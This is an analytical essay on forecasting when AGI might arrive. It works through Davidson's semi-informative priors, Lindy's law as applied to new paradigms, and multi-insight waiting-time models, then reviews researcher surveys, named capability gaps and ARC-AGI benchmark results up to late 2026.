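He allowed an error of about 10 percent for each date. On a scale where each halving takes up the same space, windows of plus or minus 10 percent cover 29 percent of history. If each interval contains five randomly scattered events that a historian could reasonably call turning points, the chance that at least one falls inside the window is 82 percent. With ten events, it is 97 percent.

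Schmidhuber also lists several events at most points. The entry for 1400, eight lifetimes before 2040, includes the Mongol Empire, guns, printing in Europe and the Reformation. With a 10 percent error, the window runs from 1336 to 1464. European printing fits, but the Mongol Empire was at its largest in the late 1200s and the Reformation began in 1517.

He warned readers not to take the list too seriously. He was born in 1963 and hoped to live to see the event, so he might have picked out patterns that suited him. He also suggested that people may give each stretch of the past equal space in memory even though the older stretches are far longer, which would make recent events always seem to be speeding up. A list of AI breakthroughs has the same weaknesses and usually has even fewer entries.

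### A low chance in the first year

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 study for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to forecast AGI using as little information about AI as possible. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956 and was told each year only how much effort had gone into the research and that AGI had not arrived.

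Laplace's rule of succession is an old method for such problems. It treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumes that every possible value of that chance is equally likely at the start. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). Counting from 1956, there had been 64 years without success by 2020, so the rule gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. But in 1956 it would have given a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent in the first ten. With monthly trials instead of yearly ones, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99 percent.

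Davidson's solution was to choose a more sensible chance for the first year, p. After n failed years, the chance for the next one is

P(next year) = 1/(1/p + n)

With p = 1/300 and 70 failed years, this is 1/370, or about 0.27 percent. To get the chance for the next ten years, multiply the yearly chances of failure:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

Subtracting this from 1 leaves about 2.6 percent.

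Seventy years of failure have only lowered the yearly chance of AGI from 1/300 to 1/370. Davidson concludes that the lack of AGI so far isn't strong evidence against getting it soon. In this model, someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely to arrive soon must have expected from the beginning that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The result therefore depends mainly on p, which Davidson chose by looking at four reference classes:

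| Reference class | First-year chance |
| --- | --- |
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 |

He considered the first class the most relevant. Its eleven examples took a median of 75 years, but he had picked them from fields that succeeded, so he lowered his estimate. The second class is a check on the method. Scientists were trying to build perhaps ten such technologies, and giving each a high chance of success would imply an implausible number of revolutions per decade. The conjectures had the best data but, in his view, the least in common with AGI.

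Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak. He prefers a range for p of 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a ten-year chance between 0.9 and 5.6 percent after 70 years of failure. The starting date matters less than p. Counting from 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raises his estimate for 2036 only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent if p is 1/300.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of Davidson's model, objected that AI research had no clear first trial, so the probability of success on that trial means nothing. Davidson reasonably answers that nobody needs to believe in the trials. The rule amounts to a probability distribution over the total time AGI might take, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives even odds that AGI arrives within the first 299 years. But the commenter is right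 that someone has to choose that number of years, and the data hardly constrain the choice.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which ten thousand people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a hundred do. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He chose the chance of success per trial so that a field growing at a typical 4.3 percent a year would get the same forecast as before. AI research was growing faster, at about 11 percent a year, judging by published papers.

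At that rate, each calendar year contains as many trials as about 2.5 typical years, so the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 count as about 159, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The same rule with p = 1/300 gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of roughly 40/(300 + 159 + 39), or 8 percent, about twice the 4.2 percent from counting calendar years. If growth is constant, the forecast can't go much above 16/(64 + 16), or 20 percent, however fast the growth is, because faster growth also makes the past failures count for more.

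The third definition of a trial was a 1 percent increase in the compute used for the largest training run. One of Davidson's estimates for comparing compute with research was that five doublings of compute are equivalent to one doubling of researcher-years. On that basis, p = 1/300 gives even odds of AGI after compute has grown by about 27 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He estimated that it had grown by almost 18 since 1956. If developers spent at most $100 million on a training run by 2036, compute would grow by another 3.3 orders of magnitude, giving a 7 percent chance of AGI by then. If they spent $100 billion, it would grow by 6.3, giving a 13 percent chance.

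Davidson also tried versions based on the brain's computation, some of which begin counting only when training runs approach the scale of a brain. In these versions, AI's early failures barely lower the estimate. Including them raised his central estimate for compute to 15 percent. Compute has since grown at a rate closer to his faster case. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much as GPT-3, which on a logarithmic scale is already more than half of the growth in his slower case up to 2036.

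To combine the results, he assigned a weight of 30 percent to each of the three definitions and assigned the remaining 10 percent to AGI being impossible. After adjusting the weights for the failures so far, he put the chance of AGI at 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) summarises the same distribution as a 10 percent chance by about 2044 and a median after 2100.

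These figures don't account for how capable AI has become. They use only the fact that AGI hasn't been developed yet, so GPT-5 and a chess program of the 1960s would count as the same evidence. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Using his method now could give figures that are too low.

### Lindy's law and the next paradigm

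Scott Alexander uses a simpler rule in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) and gets a much shorter wait. He argues that even if AGI needs a new paradigm (a new family of methods), that paradigm could arrive soon. He was answering people who think the need for a new paradigm means AGI must be far away.

The rule is Lindy's law, according to which something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Suppose we are at a random moment in the gap between two paradigms, and t0 years of it have passed. The fraction of the gap behind us is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait will be longer than t years only if that fraction is less than t0/(t0 + t), so

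P(wait > t) = t0/(t0 + t)

The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote. Under the law, the median wait for an equally important idea is therefore nine more years. The chance that it takes more than three years is 9/(9 + 3), or 75 percent, which leaves a 25 percent chance that it comes within three. There is a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 81 years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is 16 years, and there is a 25 percent chance of one within about five.

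The law is reliable only if we are at a random moment in the gap. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, one reader argued that far more people are interested in the date of AGI near the end of the wait. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them live within the last doubling, so a random one should expect AGI within one doubling. The argument fails if interest collapses first, as it might after a disappointment, because people at the peak will then have expected AGI too soon.

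Alexander's rule is a special case of Davidson's. In Davidson's formula, the chance of waiting more than t further years has the same form, with t0 equal to 1/p + n − 1. If p is 1, t0 equals n, which gives Lindy's law. Alexander's calculation is therefore equivalent to starting out certain that a new paradigm would arrive within a year, and becoming less confident only because it didn't. Someone who in 2017 gave a new paradigm a 10 percent chance of arriving in the first year would now estimate a median wait of 18 years and a 14 percent chance of it arriving within three.

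A high starting chance is easier to defend for the next paradigm than for AGI, because AI has already had several paradigms. But an idea as important as the transformer might not be the one AGI requires. If only half of such ideas supplied what was missing, the chance of getting the right one within three years would be well below 25 percent. The conjecture data measure the wait for one specified problem to be solved, while Alexander's rule estimates the wait for any sufficiently big idea. The wait for a missing insight probably falls between the two, since several ideas might fill the same gap but most wouldn't. The choice of reference class matters more than the mathematics, because the chance within ten years is about 6 percent for a conjecture and 53 percent for a transformer-sized idea.

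### Who decides what counts as a paradigm

Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to today's language models, but applies the law only to deep learning and the transformer. Someone who counts from a different landmark gets a very different answer:

| Last paradigm | Years by 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |
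| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Training on human ratings (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 71% |
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |

(Alexander's other landmark is the neural network itself, from the 1950s.) There is some logic in this, because bigger ideas should be rarer. But sceptics who think AGI needs an advance bigger than deep learning can use the same law to support a median of 59 years. Alexander's argument works much less well against them than against people who think AGI needs another advance as big as the transformer.

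Landmarks are also hard to recognize when they appear. In 2018 few people could have known that the transformer would belong on the list, so a forecaster applying the law then would probably have counted from deep learning. The next paradigm may likewise be in a paper that has already been published. Schmidhuber's point about memory is a good reason not to conclude from the shrinking gaps between landmarks, from 43 years to 7, 5 and 2, that the next is only months away. People in 2060 may not think that the advances of 2022 and 2024 deserve separate entries.

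Past breakthroughs are also a weak test of the law. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the law would have given a median wait of nine more years for the next breakthrough. Deep learning took another 34, but the law would have given a 21 percent chance of a wait at least that long. In 2016, it would have given a median wait of six years. The transformer came one year later, and the law would have given a 14 percent chance of a breakthrough that soon. The law makes almost any wait fairly plausible, so neither result counts heavily against it.

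Alexander considers whether new paradigms get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He answers that fields also attract more researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. He adds that AI research has grown unusually fast and will soon have help from AI systems, so he treats the law as an upper bound on the wait. But he also argues that the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. If so, much of the growth in AI research isn't going into the search for a replacement, and counting all of it makes the wait look too short.

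### From the idea to its use

ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks a similar delay is unlikely next time, because developers spent most of those years building up to large training runs and now have the computers for them. A company willing to bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly train a model the size of a human brain.

That removes one cause of delay, but researchers would still have to find out how to make the method work at scale, which took years with language models, as Greenblatt pointed out to Byrnes. A two-year lag would move Alexander's 25 percent point from three years to five and his median from nine years to eleven. Lags can be far longer. On Alexander's list, more than forty years separate the multi-layer perceptron from modern deep learning, although slow computers caused much of that delay and would cause less of the next one.

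He also argues for ignoring the gap altogether. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have, after which progress will resume from where it stopped. The best forecast would then extend the current trend, even if language models can't reach AGI. This is plausible if one of the existing proposals works. But the sceptics dispute whether any of them does, and if none does, someone will have to come up with a new idea before companies can try it.

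### Waiting for several insights

Lindy's law gives the wait for one idea. If AGI needs two, the law can't simply be used twice, because the clock goes back to zero when the first idea arrives and the formula then predicts the second immediately. A better way is to treat ideas as arriving at random at a steady but unknown rate. Lindy's law follows if our uncertainty about the rate has a particular shape (an exponential distribution with an average of one idea per t0 years), and the chance of getting at least k ideas within t years is then

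(t/(t0 + t))^k

With t0 = 9, the chance of two transformer-sized ideas arriving within three years is 1/16, or about 6 percent, compared with 25 percent for one. The median wait rises from 9 years for one to about 22 for both. Alexander's reply is therefore much weaker against sceptics who think two such ideas are missing.

Benson-Tilsen, who thinks many insights may be missing, suggests a related model in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He would start with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution gives the total wait for k events that happen one after another at a known average rate r. The chance that all k have happened by time t is

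P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

He gives no values for r or k. As an illustration only, suppose researchers find one insight every eight years on average. Over ten years, rt is then 10/8, or 1.25, and the chance of finding all the missing insights is 71 percent if one is missing, 36 percent if two are, 13 percent if three are and 1 percent if five are. Nobody has measured the true rate, and a different rate would change all these figures.

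Benson-Tilsen would also stretch the distributions to allow for changes in how many people do original AI research. Suppose the rate of insight grows by 11 percent a year, in step with the number of papers. Ten years then contain as much searching as 17.6 years at today's rate. Alternatively, suppose that researchers can look for all the insights at once, with a separate group working on each and taking eight years on average:

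| Insights needed | One after another | One after another, rate growing 11% a year | All at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 71% | 89% | 71% |
| 2 | 36% | 65% | 51% |
| 3 | 13% | 38% | 36% |
| 5 | 1% | 7% | 18% |

The figures for a growing rate are probably too optimistic if, as Benson-Tilsen argues, extra researchers add little when each insight depends on the last. If the rate grew only with the square root of the number of researchers, the chance of finding three insights in ten years would be 23 percent instead of 38 percent. Searching for all the insights at once helps only if they don't depend on one another and there are enough people for every group. If the same researchers divide themselves among the problems, and move to another whenever they solve one, the total rate and the odds in the first column stay the same.

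In the Erlang model, where success requires several insights that arrive at a known rate, the chance of success each year rises as the wait gets longer, because researchers may already have found some of the insights without anyone noticing how few were left. The chance stays the same on the conjecture curve, and it falls in Davidson's basic model and under Lindy's law, because each failure suggests that the problem is hard.

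Davidson found a similar effect when he assumed that AGI needs several independent breakthroughs. He kept the chance of success within the first hundred years at about 25 percent and recalculated the chance by 2036. It was 4.2 percent with one breakthrough, 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred. The chance rises because needing more breakthroughs makes early success nearly impossible, so the same 25 percent has to fall in later decades. The model also doesn't assume that any particular number of breakthroughs is still missing. Davidson notes that in a version where the steps come in order, just one might remain. Someone who is confident that three or more are missing should give a much lower figure.

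Few people can be that confident, so Benson-Tilsen proposes a mixture. A forecaster who thinks one, two, three and five missing insights are equally likely would average the first column of the table and get about 30 percent for the next ten years. Nearly all of that comes from the cases with one or two insights.

His own forecast also needs a mixture. A model in which seven insights are missing and one arrives every eight years on average would roughly match his median date of 2075. But that model gives only about a 0.1 percent chance of AGI within twelve and a half years, whereas he gave 3 to 10 percent within ten to fifteen. He says the difference allows for his model being wrong, and even a small chance that only one insight is missing would produce it.

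## What researchers say is missing, and how such claims have fared

A forecast based on missing insights depends heavily on how many remain, and nobody can count ideas that people haven't had yet. Forecasters can at least ask AI researchers what they think current systems lack, and check how earlier answers to that question turned out.

### What the surveys asked

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of its community. TechSpot reported that 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people responded. Of these, 67 percent were mainly affiliated with a university and 19 percent with a corporate lab. About 20 percent were students, and 53 percent were in North America.

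The 76 percent figure doesn't show how much respondents thought was missing. Someone who thinks AGI needs one more training method and someone who thinks it needs three major scientific breakthroughs would both have answered "unlikely". It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. AAAI ran the survey between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were just appearing, and respondents could have seen those models either as more scaling or as a departure from it. TechSpot described the result as doubt about adding computing power and data, but AAAI's question was broader.

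The sample may be skewed too. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and AAAI warns of self-selection among the 31 percent who chose robotics and other "embodied" AI. The same problem could affect the answers about AGI. According to the report, AI also went through several "winters" after inflated promises, and researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future. Some academics may therefore say "unlikely" out of habit. People at AI companies have the opposite incentive, but they made up less than a fifth of the sample.

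Respondents disagreed about what is missing. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit symbols and rules, as a logic program does. The other 38.2 percent put the share at a quarter or less. The report, written by 24 researchers, lists as an open question whether such reasoning needs breakthroughs beyond both language models and symbolic methods. Its chapter on embodied AI suggests that researchers may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks.

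AI Impacts' surveys asked researchers to imagine that the past decade had brought only half as much of some input, such as falling computing costs or algorithmic progress, and to estimate how much less AI would have advanced. The answers show what researchers think drove past progress, but not whether an idea is missing, because an idea nobody has had can't have contributed to that progress. The 2023 survey also came before the first reasoning models.

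AI has advanced quickly since AAAI's survey. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, the leading reasoning models scored at most 3 percent in spring 2025, and the best model scored 95.8 percent in November 2026. This is evidence against the prediction that current approaches would stall immediately. But the respondents had said only that scaling probably wouldn't lead to AGI, and they could still be right.

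### Named gaps and the companies betting on them

Before leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025, Yann LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by ..." (large language models), according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. He thinks LLMs lack a world model, an internal picture of how the world works that lets a system predict the effects of its actions.

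LeCun's design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the summary, so it can ignore detail that doesn't matter. By contrast, a language model predicts the next word, and many image generators predict individual pixels. LeCun would pair JEPA with a second system that acts and learns from the consequences, using JEPA as a world model to try out actions before taking them. A robot running one version, V-JEPA 2, moved specific objects on command although it had never seen them before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is trying to extend this approach to planning in general, including how an office worker breaks a large goal into steps.

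Another gap on Transformer's list is sample efficiency, the ability to learn from little experience. The article's writer learned to drive in about 50 hours, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation. Waymo surely didn't need all of those miles to drive as well as a learner, so the ratio exaggerates the gap, which is still clearly large. A related gap is continual learning. Developers usually fix a language model's parameters when training ends, so the model doesn't keep learning from its work as a person does.

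Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and later left to found Safe Superintelligence, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks AI is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Transformer reports that most of the start-ups looking for a successor to language models are working on world models or reinforcement learning, and that at least one won't reveal what it is doing. The billions invested in these companies show that serious people believe something is missing, but they aren't independent evidence of what it is, since the companies are trying different approaches.

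The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. In a 2025 lecture, as described by R&D World, he argued that they often fail on problems unlike those in their training data, and that this weakness is structural. He expects human-level AI to need several specialised parts because he thinks the mind has parts that work differently. Marcus also quoted praise from Richard Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" many people had taken as an argument for scaling language models. R&D World calls this a reversal by Sutton, though he could consistently believe that general methods win and doubt that language models are general enough.

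Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, takes the other side in the same article. He said in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived and that he expected it within a couple of years. He admitted that the systems were still "jagged", superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. He described progress from one model to the next and didn't name any missing idea.

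In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as betting in 2026 that there is another architecture to find, as big an improvement over transformers as transformers were over LSTMs. Marcus treats this as a retreat from Altman's claim, fourteen months earlier, to know how to build AGI. But Altman said only that a much better architecture probably exists, which doesn't necessarily put him at odds with Brockman or with his own earlier claim. Such an architecture could save a great deal of compute without being necessary for AGI.

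Marcus also says that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has given up on pure scaling, but doesn't quote him. Researchers at Hassabis's company, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), write in *From AGI to ASI* that progress might continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, but that current methods might equally well reach their limits by then. They attribute most past gains in efficiency to many small improvements. This fits with continued progress, but it conflicts with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the gain.

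Some of these gaps have narrowed recently. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI argued that a system can't learn to act in the world by passively absorbing text or video. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model that can also control robots. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Its predecessor, released about ten weeks earlier, scored 27.6 percent. Anthropic says the improvement extends to tasks it never explicitly trained the model to do. These are the company's own claims, and simulated objects are easier to handle than real ones, but the result makes it harder to argue that physical skill needs a separate kind of AI.

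Other gaps are still wide. For example, language models state falsehoods with confidence. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best model in November 2026 scored 54 on a test of factual knowledge and such errors, on a scale from −100 to +100.

### What Chollet said was missing

Claims about missing ideas are usually too vague to check. François Chollet, a deep learning researcher, made his unusually testable in 2019 by publishing a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, the solver draws a line between single blue squares and colours blue every rectangle the line crosses. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising solutions helps little.

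Chollet thought that developers were confusing memorised skill with general intelligence. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* summarises his argument that cheaper computing had driven most of deep learning's advances, and that making models bigger had reached its limits. He proposes a system that would adapt to a new problem by constructing a solution, as a programmer does, and would keep a library of reusable ideas that grows with each problem it solves. The Decoder reports that he founded a lab, NDEA, to build it.

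For years the scores supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4o, the product of a much larger effort, scored 5 percent in 2024. A straight line through those two scores would have reached 75 percent around 2080. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent when it used 172 times as much compute. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could.

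His organisation, ARC Prize, then published two harder versions. The table combines these early results with scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and its report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Date | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – | – |
| o3, early version | December 2024 | 75.7–87.5% | – | – |
| o3, medium effort | spring 2025 | 53% | 3% at most | – |
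| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Whether o3 contained a new idea is debatable. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, an old method, and let it reason at length before answering. ARC Prize described the compute used while answering as something else to scale, and warned that developers were sacrificing a lot of efficiency for accuracy. With 172 times the compute, o3's error rate only about halved, from 24.3 to 12.5 percent. Still, four years of scaling earlier models had raised scores by 5 points. If a missing insight can be an existing idea that nobody had made work, reasoning models supplied one.

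The choice of trend mattered more for forecasting. A forecaster who extended the ARC-AGI scores would have been wrong by decades, while one who extended the combined index by Ho and colleagues would have been only slightly too pessimistic, even without foreseeing the change of method.

### Two scores for one model

Chollet (2025) gave a new diagnosis in the abstract of a talk in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*. He wrote that large-scale pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of data, "has plateaued on true generalization", and he called for tests of how well systems explore unfamiliar environments and how efficiently they learn new skills.

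ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is such a test. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. Astra's best score with it was 62.7 percent. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them. With this harness, Astra reached 99.9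 percent. Only the 62.7 percent compares Astra with other companies' models under equal conditions. The results page doesn't list the harness used for the November scores, but it gives Astra 99.95 percent, so those scores shouldn't be compared with the 62.7 percent.

With the effort setting at "high", Astra scored 54.8 percent on one harness and 99.9 percent on the other, with no retraining in between. Most of what it lacked on these games was therefore a way to keep hold of its own earlier thinking, which engineers could supply from outside the model. Researchers have listed memory as a gap for years. This is a modest form of it, because the games are short and nothing the model learns changes its parameters. Still, supplying what looked like a missing ability required no new insight into intelligence.

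ARC Prize had also expected people to stay ahead in action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs. It assumed that even an AI system that solved a game would have to explore much more than a person. About six months later, Astra at its highest setting, with the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

Chollet's diagnosis has held up better than his doubts about scaling. Astra's notes described objects, rules and plans in a compact algebra-like notation that it invented as it played. In another harness, where it could run code, it wrote programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added the rules of combat, then modelled the guards' patrols and compared its predictions with what happened. This is close to the programmer-like problem solving that Chollet said AI needed, although he wanted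 one library that keeps growing and Astra built new tools for each game. Astra also came from a company he thought was taking the wrong approach. Its results make the question AAAI asked researchers about symbolic techniques less clear-cut, because a neural network wrote the symbolic programs itself.

ARC Prize doesn't claim Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize thinks an AGI should be able to solve them with the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

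### When researchers thought nothing was missing

Chollet underestimated what was coming, while some of the founders of AI overestimated it. In 1956 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell presented the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Soon afterwards they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

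Simon had a working program and a plausible theory that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols and searching for solutions. The approach ran into trouble outside logic and games. In the 1970s, researchers interviewed doctors and wrote down their knowledge as hundreds of if-then rules for a program that diagnosed infections. Transformer points out that the rules left out whatever the doctors knew but couldn't put into words. People who thought of intelligence as explicit reasoning had little reason to list such knowledge as an obstacle. Today's systems acquire much of it by learning from examples, an approach Simon wasn't counting on.

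Frank Rosenblatt was working on learning at the same time. His perceptron, from the late 1950s, adjusted the strength of its connections with experience. The New York Times called it the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk, see, write and be conscious. By 1971 most of the field had abandoned this approach for hand-written rules. Language models descend from the perceptron, with far more units in many layers. Rosenblatt was broadly right about the method, but a forecaster who believed the newspaper would have been wrong by more than half a century. Rosenblatt lacked good ways to train deep networks, and the data and computers to do it.

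People who argue that the transformer is already the algorithm in outline may be right, as Rosenblatt was, and AGI could still be far away. But the perceptron could do almost nothing useful in 1958, while language models already do a great deal of paid work, so optimists today have much better evidence than Simon or Rosenblatt had. Marcus, who says he has heard for a quarter of a century that a little more data would solve the problem, would answer that every generation of optimists thinks its evidence is better.

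### The missing update

The first computer to become chess champion couldn't do anything except play chess. People had expected a machine that played so well to be intelligent in other ways too, and they learned that chess needs less general intelligence than they had thought.

Benson-Tilsen thinks people should draw a similar conclusion from language models. He agrees in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that the models' abilities show that developers have made something surprisingly general. But he says people should also conclude that the tasks these models can do require less general intelligence than they had supposed. He calls this second conclusion the missing update because many people don't draw it.

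Some invented numbers show how much difference it can make. Suppose a forecaster gives a new system a 10 percent chance of being generally intelligent. A generally intelligent system would pass a certain test 90 percent of the time, and any other system 1 percent of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is generally intelligent rises to

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009) = 91%

Now suppose the forecaster had allowed a 20 percent chance that the test is easier than it looks, in which case a system without general intelligence would pass 60 percent of the time. There are then three ways to get a pass:

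- The system is generally intelligent: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- It isn't, and the test is as hard as it looks: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0072
- It isn't, and the test is easier than it looks: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.108

The chance of general intelligence after a pass is now 0.09/0.2052, or 44 percent. The chance that the test was easier than it looked has risen from 20 to 61 percent. A pass is still good evidence of general intelligence, but a fairly small doubt about the test cuts the effect of a pass by about half.

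Benson-Tilsen says the many different tests that language models pass may be easy for a common reason. Otherwise, it would be odd for all of them to be too easy. He thinks most of a language model's concepts are already in its training data. When a person says certain things about category theory, a branch of mathematics, listeners can infer that the person would recognise the same structures in a new setting and could modify them. Benson-Tilsen says this inference fails for a system whose developers optimised it to do well on short tasks with clear scores and plenty of examples.

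ARC-AGI-1 seems to have been easier than it looked. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles, with the answers to the test puzzles hidden. Training took an hour and a half on one gaming graphics chip, and the model scored 44 percent on the public puzzles. GPT-4o had scored 5 percent on a different set, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a network trained only on coloured grids can evidently do well on a test meant to detect general intelligence. The same approach scored only 7 percent on version 2. An easy test is a less convincing explanation for the result on version 3, where Astra explored new games and needed fewer moves than most people.

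It is reasonable to change a test for AGI after learning that it was too easy, but someone who changes it after every success is no longer making a claim that evidence could refute. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Marcus answered that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticises both of them, Marcus for helping to develop one definition of AGI and then turning to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

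When readers pressed Benson-Tilsen to say what would change his mind, he named three achievements in the comments on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*: inventing many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, doing insightful science unaided, and matching the language models of the time with 300 times less training data, without distilling a larger model.

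One reader suggested a sharper test, in which an AI system would have to solve over 95 percent of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, starting from only the axioms of set theory and without having seen any human mathematics. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would be astonishing. He was much less sure about a score of 25 percent, because some problems may only require manipulating given concepts skilfully, which he expects AI to be very good at. He thinks the hard part is coming up with new concepts, thinking in terms of them, and then building further concepts on them.

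AI systems have made progress relevant to his first criterion. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. This doesn't clearly meet his standard, because a proof can be correct without introducing a concept that mathematicians go on to use. As for training data, Vakde still considers sample efficiency the most important problem in AI. Astra's few moves don't settle that, because they measure only the experience it needed within a game, not the enormous amount of data it trained on beforehand.

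Benson-Tilsen also objected to the demand for tests. He argued that people judge intent in criminal trials without reducing it to a score, and should be able to judge understanding the same way. He has a point, but forecasters who disagree about such a judgement have no way to check later who was right.

### After a gap closes

The speed at which named gaps have closed is evidence of how fast developers can close a gap once they can measure it. On ARC-AGI-1, models took more than four years to go from GPT-3's zero to o3's 75.7 percent. On ARC-AGI-2, they went from 3 percent to over 90 in about fifteen months. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra reached 99.9 percent six months after the benchmark's release. This supports Demski's side of the whack-a-mole argument, which depends on later gaps closing faster than earlier ones. Three points are too few to extrapolate from, however. If each new gap took 40 percent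 as long as the one before, all the remaining gaps, however many there are, would close within four months of Astra's result, which is implausible.

Gaps probably also close faster when there is a benchmark for them, because developers can see whether a change helped and can train their models on similar problems. Long-term memory, for instance, was still a gap nine years after Muehlhauser listed it. A forecaster who treats the speed of progress on ARC-AGI as typical will be too optimistic about abilities that nobody knows how to score.

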